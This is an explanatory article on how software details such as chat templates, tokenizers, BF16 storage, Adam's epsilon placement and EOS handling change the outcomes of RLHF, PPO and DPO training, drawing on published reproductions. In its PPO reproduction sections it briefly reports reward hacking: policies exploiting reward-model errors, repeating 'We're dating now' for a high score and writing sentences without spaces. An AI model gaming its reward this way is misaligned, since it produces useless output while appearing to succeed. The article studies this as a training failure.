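# How infrastructure choices change the results of preference optimization

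## How preference optimization works and what software runs it

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The judgements may come from people or other models. Developers use it late in training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, safer or better written. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with the PPO algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but uses a simpler loss function.

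A research paper presents a preference optimization method as a formula. The software that runs the training has many layers, including text formatting code, a tokenizer, routines for the graphics processor (GPU), a number format, and a scheme for spreading the model over several machines. The formula leaves most of the details of these layers unspecified, and papers seldom report them. So when researchers find that one method beats another, some of the gap may come from differences in the software used to run them.

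### From imitation to preferences

Preference optimization usually starts from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers by raising the probability it gives to each of their tokens (words or pieces of words). One copy of the resulting model, called the policy, continues training, while a frozen copy, called the reference model, is used to measure how much the policy has changed.

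Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe what RLHF adds to this. The SFT model writes pairs of answers, human labellers pick the better one of each pair, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

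Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (w for winner), y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

E is an average over prompts and over answers that the policy generates. The KL term is the average amount by which the policy's log-probability for its own answers exceeds that of the reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would move toward text for which the reward model's scores are very unreliable.

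DPO rests on the fact that this objective has a known best solution: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) is hopelessly expensive. But if one solves the equation for r, Z(x) enters only as the extra term β · log Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels, and the DPO loss remains:

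L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

The average E now runs over a fixed dataset of pairs. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of two answers under two models. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training uses no reward model and no sampling. The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, more strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

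Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. A comparison like this tests the software used to run each method as well as the method's formula.

### PPO, the importance ratio and GRPO

PPO-based RLHF alternates between two jobs. A sampler generates answers, and a trainer updates the weights. Generation is slow, so PPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, and after the first of them the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch. The importance ratio corrects for this, token by token:

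ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

a_t is the token at position t, s_t is the prompt together with the tokens before it, and π_old is the policy as it stood when it sampled the answer. PPO maximizes

E_t[ min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ]

where E_t is an average over tokens and A_t is the advantage, an estimate of how much better this token turned out than one would have expected at that point. The function clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, gives the reason: without a constraint, maximization would produce excessively large updates.

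With ε = 0.2, the objective for a token with a positive advantage goes flat once the policy has made that token 1.2 times as likely as before, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective goes flat when the token's probability falls below 0.8 times its earlier value. If the policy has instead made a positive-advantage token less likely or a negative-advantage token more likely, clipping does not apply and the gradient can still correct the change.

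To estimate advantages PPO trains yet another network, the value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them as R_1 to R_G, and gives every token of answer i the same advantage:

A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group's scores ) / ( standard deviation of the group's scores )

The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO. The scores may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is right.

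Software computes the ratio as the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities, one newly computed and one stored. Before the first update, this difference should be exactly zero. If the two computations disagree by 0.2, the ratio is 1.22 and the clip is active before the policy has learned anything. The trainer and sampler are often separate programs, and such disagreements, known as the training–inference mismatch, do occur.

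### One preference pair from text to checkpoint

DPO is the easier method to trace through the software. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, gives an example in which the prompt is "What color is the sky?", the preferred answer is "It is blue." and the rejected answer is "It is green."

First, the software uses a chat template to turn each conversation into a single string. The template wraps each message in role markers and adds special tokens, which can include beginning-of-sequence (BOS) and end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens. TRL applies the template to structured messages but not to plain strings, so the file format alone can change the model's input. Another codebase may also run DPO but insert a default system message or omit the final EOS token.

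The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with a number. The main hazard at this step is truncation. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of prompt and answer. A program that has a limit of 2,048, or that keeps the end of the text instead, trains on different data when sequences are long. Padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long, needs its own token. If the tokenizer has none, TRL uses the EOS token. A program that identifies padding by looking for that token will also ignore the EOS token that marks the real end of the answer.

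The network then runs a forward pass, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and a fused kernel performs several in one pass to save time and memory. Two kernels for the same operation may add the same numbers in a different order, and since computers round after each addition, the last digits of the results can differ. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a source of larger differences. With dropout on, the policy and the reference model would give different log-probabilities for the same text even with identical weights. TRL disables it in both models by default.

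The choice of reference model varies. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model, and if none is available, they first train one on the preferred answers. TRL uses the model the run starts from unless the user supplies a reference.

In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes out the few lines of code that turn scores into log-probabilities. The score at one position predicts the token at the next, so the code shifts the lists of scores and tokens against each other by one place. It then converts the scores to log-probabilities, picks out the entry for the token that actually follows, multiplies by a mask that is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for everything else, and adds up the results. Lambert advises computing log-probabilities directly, because computing probabilities first and then taking the logarithm loses precision on unlikely tokens. He also lists several mistakes that don't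 stop training but make the model learn the wrong thing, including counting prompt tokens in the loss and treating the EOS token inconsistently. Counting prompt tokens doesn't change the DPO loss, because both answers share the prompt and its log-probability cancels when the loss subtracts one answer from the other, but PPO has no such cancellation.

*Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, reproduces the core of the original DPO implementation, in which the loss takes four lines of code. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both brackets in the formula are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693, whatever the data. A DPO run that starts at a different value is worth checking. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of "It is blue." is 2 above its reference value and that of "It is green." is 3 below. With β = 0.1, TRL's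 default, the value inside σ is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

Codebases can also differ in when they compute the reference log-probabilities. Some run the reference model alongside the model being trained. Others run it over the whole dataset in advance and store the results, which Lambert says halves peak memory. TRL supports both methods, but it does not allow stored log-probabilities with Liger, a set of fused kernels. A user who has stored log-probabilities and wants to try these faster kernels therefore also has to switch to computing the log-probabilities during training.

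A GPU can rarely hold a full batch, so with gradient accumulation the program processes several micro-batches and sums their gradients before updating the weights. The result should equal that of one large batch, but this depends on how the program averages the loss. In his lecture, Lambert takes two answers, of 5 and 10 tokens, in which every token has a loss of 1 except the last token of each answer, which has a loss of 10. Averaging within each answer and then across answers gives 2.35, and a token in the short answer counts twice as much in the update as a token in the long one. Averaging over all 15 tokens counts them equally and gives 2.2.

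If each answer is in its own micro-batch, a program that averages over tokens within each micro-batch and then averages the two results gets 2.35, even if the programmer wanted 2.2. SFT, PPO and GRPO can all have this problem. Standard DPO mostly avoids it because each pair contributes one number, regardless of answer length.

The optimizer, usually Adam or its close relative AdamW, then turns the gradient into an update. Both keep two running averages for every weight. For a model of 7 billion weights in 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and running averages together take 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU holds, and PPO also needs room for the reward, value and reference models. Libraries such as DeepSpeed and PyTorch's FSDP therefore split weights, gradients or optimizer state across several devices, which is called sharding. Their settings determine the precision in which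 devices add up gradients and whether part of the optimizer's work moves to the CPU. Sharding also makes it harder to limit the size of gradients. TRL shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 1, and a sharded program can do this correctly only if it measures the length across all devices.

Finally, the software saves a checkpoint, the set of files another program needs to load the model. It contains the weights and configuration, and normally the tokenizer and its template. The number format can change again at this point.

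### Number formats and lost updates

Computers store a fractional number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its position within that scale. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000000019 |
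| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000015 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00012 |

For a weight near 0.02, the closest BF16 value is 0.02002, and its neighbours are 0.01990 and 0.02014. If the optimizer adds 0.0000005, the sum is still far closer to 0.02002 than to 0.02014, so it rounds back to 0.02002 and the update is lost. The same happens if the next step adds the same amount. FP16 is eight times finer at this scale but would still lose the update. An FP32 copy of the weight keeps each change, and after 123 such steps the total passes the halfway point to 0.02014 and the BF16 version of the weight changes.

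An update of that size is ordinary. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is 0.000001, and an Adam step seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, derives a maximum step of 7.3 times the learning rate for PyTorch's default settings. Even that step is well under half the gap between adjacent BF16 values near 0.02. Singh also gives the general rule that BF16 loses every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. Together, these figures imply that a DPO run at TRL's default rate, with BF16 weights and no FP32 copy, could not change any weight larger than about 0.004, however long it ran.

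The standard remedy is mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format but keeps the weights that the optimizer updates in FP32. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 99% of weights look unchanged in BF16 from one step to the next, across models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights from three families. The FP32 copy lets changes too small to show up in BF16 accumulate over many steps instead of being lost.

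One line of a script can determine whether the FP32 copy exists. If the user gives TRL a model's name, TRL loads the model in FP32. If the user loads the model first and passes it to TRL, current versions of the underlying Transformers library use the format in the model's configuration, which is BF16 for many recent models. The two scripts then run the same loss on the same data but store their updates in different formats, unless the optimizer or the sharding library makes its own FP32 copy.

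Singh measured how much this hurts performance, though in supervised training of robot-control models, which involves no preferences. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, a small model named SmolVLA succeeded on 4.3% of simulated tasks under the default storage of LeRobot, a robotics library that keeps most trainable weights in BF16. With an FP32 copy, it succeeded on 49.3%. At the default learning rate, which is ten times higher, it succeeded on 59.3% without the copy and 69.5% with it. The final training losses at that rate were close, 0.29 and 0.26, so someone watching the loss curve would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

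### Bugs, choices and hyperparameters

A bug makes a program behave differently from how its developers intended or documented. Once someone points out the bug, people agree on the correct behaviour. For example, it is a bug if only the first micro-batch's gradient reaches the optimizer.

An implementation choice is legitimate when the published method doesn't specify what to do and competent programmers implement it differently. One such choice is whether to average the loss by token or by answer. Another is where to apply the KL penalty, which PPO code usually subtracts from the reward and GRPO code adds to the loss.

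Hyperparameters are the numbers that a method explicitly leaves to be tuned, such as β, ε, the learning rate and the batch size. Papers usually report them, but report implementation choices much less often. Bugs are hardly ever reported because the researchers do not know about them.

Telling a deliberate choice from a bug can require reading the documentation as well as the code. Singh checked 12 codebases for robot models and found that in 9 of them a default or documented recipe stores trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 copy. openpi's developers say so in their README and add that training in this format reaches higher losses than in FP32, so theirs is a choice, though perhaps a poor one. LeRobot's guides for two other models recommend the same kind of storage but incorrectly call it "mixed precision". This is much closer to a bug, because users who follow the guides get something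 other than what the guides describe.

Software defaults can also set hyperparameters without the user noticing. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is one fiftieth of the default in the general-purpose trainer it is built on. Someone who adds the DPO loss to the general trainer and keeps that trainer's default rate is running a very different experiment from someone who uses TRL's DPO defaults. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

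An infrastructure choice may even have the same kind of effect as changing a hyperparameter. Singh acknowledges that BF16 storage acts somewhat like a lower learning rate because it discards small updates, but he compared his settings only at equal rates. He cites an experiment on a small language model in which the FP32 copy gave a better held-out loss at two learning rates but a worse one at a third, higher rate. A gap measured at a single learning rate may therefore shrink or reverse when the rate is tuned separately for each program.

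### What shows that a detail mattered

The clearest way to show the effect of an infrastructure choice is to change only that choice. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this for two bugs in the supervised fine-tuning code of OpenRLHF, another open-source training library. With both bugs present, the model averaged 48.3 on a set of reasoning benchmarks. Correcting only the way the program averaged the loss raised the score to 49.1, correcting only the optimizer raised it to 53.4, and correcting both raised it to 54.0. The optimizer fix accounts for nearly all of the gain, which testing only the two fixes together would not have shown.

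They also compared the repaired program with verl, a separately written codebase, and the gradient sizes now matched. A change can raise the score by compensating for some other fault, but agreement between two independent programs makes that much less likely.

Repeated runs matter because training is noisy. Each run starts from a random seed that fixes, among other things, the order of the data. In Singh's experiments, runs that differed only in their seed scored up to 6.2 points apart, and moving one run to another type of GPU shifted its score by 4 points. In that setting, a 3-point gain from a single pair of runs would be almost no evidence of a real improvement. Singh trained SmolVLA with three seeds per setting and decided beforehand to count a difference as large only if it reached 10 points and exceeded the spread between seeds. The 10.2-point gain from the FP32 copy at the default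 learning rate barely met this standard. When he let the robot re-plan every 10 actions instead of every 50, the gain shrank to 4.2 points and fell short, though every run with the copy still beat every run without it. His comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the copy, because without it AdamW stores its running averages in BF16 too, and he did not test the two changes separately.

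Reading the source code without running it can miss precision problems. Singh had read the code for SmolVLA's default recipe and judged it safe. When he built the training setup and inspected it, he found that 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in BF16, because one part of the model had inherited the format from another part's configuration. SmolVLA also accepted a setting for FP32, but the setting had no effect.

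## Reproducing OpenAI's early RLHF results

Early evidence that PPO's results depend on the details of its code came from experiments on simulated robots. OpenAI researchers introduced PPO in 2017 as a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both methods are designed to keep each new policy close to the previous one. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence between the two, so each update requires solving a constrained optimization problem, which takes a lot of computation. PPO clips the importance ratio instead. PPO scored higher than TRPO on benchmarks, and most researchers credited the clipping.

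### PPO's lead over TRPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) identifies nine features of OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely describes. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, lowers the learning rate during training, draws the starting weights from a special distribution, and clips the value model's predictions. TRPO could use nearly all of these features too, but the TRPO implementations that researchers had compared with PPO lacked them.

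For the four features just named, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with all 16 on–off combinations, using five seeds and a search over learning rates for each. Reward scaling, learning-rate decay and the special starting weights each made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its best scores. They then ran both algorithms with and without the extra features on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each average score:

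| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The usual comparison, between the first row and the last, gives the extras only to PPO, which leads by 501 points on Walker2d. Without the extras, PPO trails TRPO there by 56 points. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 points in the usual comparison but trails by 224 when TRPO has the extras too. That last figure probably overstates TRPO's advantage a little, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI's code.

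They also removed the clip from PPO and used a search to choose the extras. This version scored about the same as full PPO on Humanoid, slightly lower on Hopper and 425 points lower on Walker2d. The clip may well help on some tasks, then, but the version without it scored higher on all three than PPO with the clip and no extras.

This is partly because the clip cannot limit the first update after each round of sampling. Every probability ratio equals 1 at that point, so the gradient is the same as it would be without a clip, and the optimizer alone determines how far the policy moves. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping range.

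These agents were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the effects. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the general lesson that the implementation is part of the algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues distinguished their nine features, which change the algorithm on purpose, from choices they set aside, such as whether to use PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two main software frameworks for neural networks. The choice of framework turned out to matter in RLHF as well.

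### Matching the 2019 code

OpenAI published its first RLHF results for language models in 2019, in a paper by Ziegler and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 to continue short passages of text in a particular style, such as a more positive or more descriptive one. The code was public, but it needed an obsolete version of TensorFlow and ran only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte GPUs of a specific type. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the code in PyTorch. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets.

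The reproduction eventually produced learning curves nearly identical to the original's on the style tasks, but this required copying many small behaviours of OpenAI's code. For instance, OpenAI's sampler divides the network's scores by a temperature before it picks a token, and the code that computes log-probabilities has to do the same. In an informal test without this division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

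The two frameworks also compute variance differently by default. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values n, while PyTorch divides it by n − 1. For nine sample rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the results are 0.0667 and 0.0750. The difference almost vanishes in large batches, but it could confuse someone comparing two programs number by number on a small test case.

### Where Adam adds epsilon

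The most surprising difference was in the optimizer. Of Adam's two running averages for each weight, m_t follows the gradient and v_t the squared gradient, where t counts the updates so far. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects them to m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β1^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β2^t), where β1 and β2 set how slowly the averages change. A small constant ε keeps the program from dividing by zero. With learning rate α, PyTorch changes the weight by

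α · m̂_t / ( √v̂_t + ε )

TensorFlow uses a rearranged version that appears in the original Adam paper:

α · [ √(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t) ] · m_t / ( √v_t + ε )

To compare them, replace m_t with (1 − β1^t) · m̂_t and √v_t with √(1 − β2^t) · √v̂_t in the second formula, then divide top and bottom by √(1 − β2^t). The result is

α · m̂_t / ( √v̂_t + ε / √(1 − β2^t) )

TensorFlow's effective epsilon is ε divided by √(1 − β2^t). With the same ε and the usual β2 of 0.999, it is about 32 times PyTorch's at the first update, 10 times at the tenth, 3.2 times at the hundredth and 1.3 times at the thousandth, so PyTorch takes larger early steps.

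How much larger PyTorch's update is depends on the gradient. At the first update, m̂_t is the gradient and √v̂_t is its absolute value. If ε is 0.00001, a weight whose gradient is 0.01 moves by almost the full learning rate in either framework, but one whose gradient is 0.0001 moves by 91% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 24% in TensorFlow.

To isolate the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and compared three optimizers over the first two epochs of training, including a custom PyTorch version of Adam that places ε as TensorFlow does.

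| After two epochs | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch, TensorFlow-style ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |

With standard PyTorch Adam, the policy moved about six times as far, measured by KL divergence, and clipping occurred over four times as often. Moving ε removed nearly all of the difference, which is strong evidence that its position was the cause.

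Over a whole run, the effect depended on the model. With the smallest GPT-2, both versions of Adam performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, standard PyTorch Adam produced large spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run against a target of 6. The policy had probably begun to exploit the reward model's errors. PyTorch Adam's extra movement of the weights comes early in training, so a lower learning rate at the start might have prevented much of it.

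Huang, Liu and von Werra also tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on summarization tasks, but failed. A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 in rented hardware. The reward went up, but the text was poor. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a version of their post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, includes examples. When asked to summarize a long post about family conflict, the policy repeated "We're dating now" over and over, and the reward model scored this +2.09.

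### Summarizing Reddit posts

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced a later OpenAI project on summarization (Stiennon et al., 2020). They used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters added.

Huang and colleagues used openly available Pythia models in three sizes, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning used 116,722 posts with human summaries, and the reward model was trained on 92,858 human comparisons. PPO then trained on a million generated summaries, going through the posts about eight and a half times. They ran everything with four seeds and used a learning rate of 0.000003 for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a suitable rate at each stage.

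Huang and colleagues found, as OpenAI had, that larger models did better throughout. Their 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed with human choices on 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out comparisons. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, but both are at least twice its size. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their 1B model, the closest in size, beat it. Their win rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's human ratings because they used different base models and a machine as the main judge.

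At the 1B scale, runs that differed only in their random seed also produced very different results. Two of them drifted far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned higher total rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One had learned to write whole sentences without spaces. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 in only about 40% of comparisons, which is below chance, so its high scores were a poor guide to GPT-3.5's preferences.

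The paper lists 25 implementation details. Several are observations about the data or the reward model, and the rest are choices that another programmer could have made differently. The list doesn't include the position of Adam's ε. Huang and colleagues used AdamW in PyTorch-based software, with ε set to 0.00001, and their larger models trained well. A successful PPO run evidently doesn't require TensorFlow's placement of ε, even if exactly matching OpenAI's 2019 curves does.

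### Padding, end tokens and the reward

Huang and colleagues advise against using the EOS token as padding, a common shortcut that can hide the real end of an answer during SFT. They say models trained this way often keep writing after the summary should have ended. An older version of *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual page for PPO in TRL, used this shortcut in its example code.

The reward model computes a score at every token, but its training uses only the score at the EOS token, and the others are close to meaningless. In one summary shown in the paper, the first few tokens score between −4 and −8, the final question mark scores 0.24, and the EOS token scores 0.65. The program finds the EOS token by taking the position just before the first padding token. If EOS were also used as padding, the program would take the question mark's score of 0.24 instead. OpenAI's 2019 code didn't have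 this problem because it always generated answers of the same length and read the score at the last token.

An answer that never reaches an EOS token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1 and believe OpenAI did the same. This "EOS trick" also discourages long answers, because the sampler stops after 53 tokens even if the summary is unfinished.

A score of −1 is a penalty only if other answers tend to score higher. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model's average score can be any number. OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the untrained model's answers. The 2020 project and the reproduction instead add a constant to the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0.

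Even then, a score of −1 may be too mild a penalty for an unfinished summary. For two of the posts in the paper, the 6.9B reward model gave the 1B SFT model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0, although both ended properly. If PPO used this reward model on such posts, an unfinished summary would score higher than a finished one.

Reward scale also affects the KL penalty. Doubling all scores weakens the penalty relative to the reward, just as halving β would, so the policy can move further from the reference model. Two programs with the same β but differently scaled reward models therefore apply penalties of different effective strength.

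### Measured and copied details

Huang and colleagues give a reason but no experiment for most of the 25 details. Reward whitening is the only one they tested by training policies with and without it. Whitening here means dividing the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation while keeping their mean. The policies trained with whitening won fewer comparisons and wrote shorter summaries. At equal length, the two versions did about equally well, so most of the apparent loss in quality came from the judge's preference for longer summaries.

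They also found that padding on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by a negligible 0.0005. They took the EOS trick, the choice of starting weights for the value model and the whitening of advantages from earlier code without testing their effects. They also switched dropout off without testing it, but that choice is hard to dispute because dropout would distort both the importance ratio and the KL penalty.

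*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested more of the inherited details by changing one part of PPO at a time while training a 7-billion-weight Chinese chat model. Dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread made no real difference, although it was one of the features that mattered so much for simulated robots. The KL penalty was critical, because without it, or with too little of it, the policy tended to collapse into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly. The researchers judged these tests mainly by training curves and often stopped them early, so the findings concern stability more than the quality of the final answers.

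OpenAI's summarization project started the value model from the reward model's weights, and many programs have copied this. Zheng and colleagues found that starting from the SFT model led to similar results, and that training the value model for a while before PPO begins helped more than either. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nonetheless lists the starting weights among the choices that can have a large effect. How much they matter for other models and tasks is probably still an open question.

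Normalization has also produced conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalizing rewards with running averages from past batches and then clipping them. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, tried normalizing with moving averages and found that training often diverged suddenly. Whitening the advantages within each batch worked much better for them but caused a problem late in training. Once the policy stops improving, the remaining differences between advantages are mostly noise, and whitening scales this noise up to the usual size. The updates stay as large as before but no longer improve the model, which slowly gets worse unless someone stops the run or lowers the learning rate.

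### What later codebases kept

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of preference training with 13- and 70-billion-weight models, describes a deliberately simple version of PPO. Set beside the two reproductions, it shows which habits lasted:

| | OpenAI's 2019 code | Huang and colleagues | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | off | off | off |
| Answer without a proper ending | scores −1 | scores −1 | scores −10 |
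| Reward normalization | mean 0, variance 1 | human summaries average 0 | none |
| Reward whitening | yes | tested both ways | no |
| Advantage whitening | yes | yes | yes |
| β | adjusted during training | fixed | fixed |
| Value model starts from | policy, with a new output layer | reward model | reward model |

In the 2019 code, a response ended properly if it had a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. The study also examined four other groups' PPO programs. All four whitened advantages, but only one initialized the value model from the reward model, only one adjusted β during training, and none used the EOS trick. Researchers using any of these programs could report that they used PPO, despite these differences.

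The study's results support dropping reward normalization, since its PPO runs worked well with reward models whose scores covered very different ranges. The study also reports a problem that isn't apparent from the PPO formula. To save time, the researchers generated 512 answers at once and trained on them in groups of 64. Like most PPO programs, theirs computed the log-probabilities and value estimates for all 512 before the first update, so these were slightly out of date for the later groups, and training became severely unstable. Recomputing them just before each group's update solved the problem. The larger batches cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1.

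The study's standard setup makes one update per batch of answers. The importance ratio is therefore always 1 when the trainer uses it, so PPO's policy clipping, which once seemed to explain the algorithm's success, never takes effect.

Projects that train on checkable tasks have adopted some of the same details. *Tulu 3* (2024) takes many of them from Huang's work, including zero dropout and whitened advantages, and gives a reward of −10 to answers that don't end with EOS. *VinePPO* (2024) also turns off dropout but does not normalize rewards, which already lie between 0 and 1 for its mathematics problems. It cuts off overlong answers at the length limit and scores the truncated text.

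TRL's current PPO program follows the 2024 reproduction. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* reports that in a test with the 1B model, a judge model preferred the PPO summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. However, TRL handles missing EOS tokens differently. Huang and colleagues replace the score of an unfinished answer with −1, whereas TRL subtracts a fixed amount from the reward model's score. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished answer that scores 3 still receives 2, so training does much less to teach the policy to stop.

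## Tokenizers, chat templates and converted checkpoints

In 2024 Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen released the code and trained models for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. In the README, they warn people reproducing the results that prompts occasionally start with two BOS tokens instead of one when an updated version of the Llama 3 tokenizer is used with vLLM, a widely used program for generating text. The extra token can change evaluation results. They used the older tokenizer for their own Llama 3 models and tell users of their evaluation templates to do the same.

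### Two BOS tokens, or none

The extra token appears when the chat template and the tokenizer each add one. Llama 3's template writes a BOS token into the string it produces. If the tokenizer also puts a BOS token in front of any text it receives, the prompt ends up with two. hpsun, in *two BOS token id is right?*, posted an example from Llama 3.1, whose BOS token has the number 128000. Applying the template and tokenizing in a single call gave the first sequence below. Producing a string first and tokenizing it in a separate call gave the second:

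```
128000, 128006, 9125, 128007, 271, 38766, 1303, …
128000, 128000, 128006, 9125, 128007, 271, 38766, 1303, …
```

The token IDs from 128006 to 271 are the header of the system message, and everything after them is the same in both. The fix is to tell the tokenizer not to add special tokens in the separate call.

The older Llama 3 tokenizer added no BOS token of its own, so the number of BOS tokens depended on both the tokenizer and the text:

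| | Text with the template already applied | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Older tokenizer | one BOS | no BOS |
| Updated tokenizer | two BOS | one BOS |

*Update post-processor to add bos*, pcuenq's change to the tokenizer of the Llama 3 base model, was meant to fix the problem in the right-hand column. A user who tested it reported that fine-tuning the model without a BOS token gave a high loss and an infinite gradient norm. Correcting this fault exposed another, so neither version of the tokenizer is right for every program.

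No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of the second BOS token on a preference-trained model. The SimPO README doesn't include scores with and without it. According to an earlier version of the README, the extra token was particularly likely to hurt results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts. On that benchmark, the Llama 3 Instruct model trained with SimPO scored only 1.2 points higher than the one trained with DPO, so even a small effect could matter if it differed between the two models.

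Sources disagree about how much double BOS tokens matter. Daniel Han of the fine-tuning project Unsloth said in a talk published by AI Engineer that they ruin a fine-tune by making the model less accurate when people use it. Hugging Face warns in its *Transformers documentation* that duplicated special tokens hurt performance. But a user in hpsun's thread who had the same problem noticed no clear effect.

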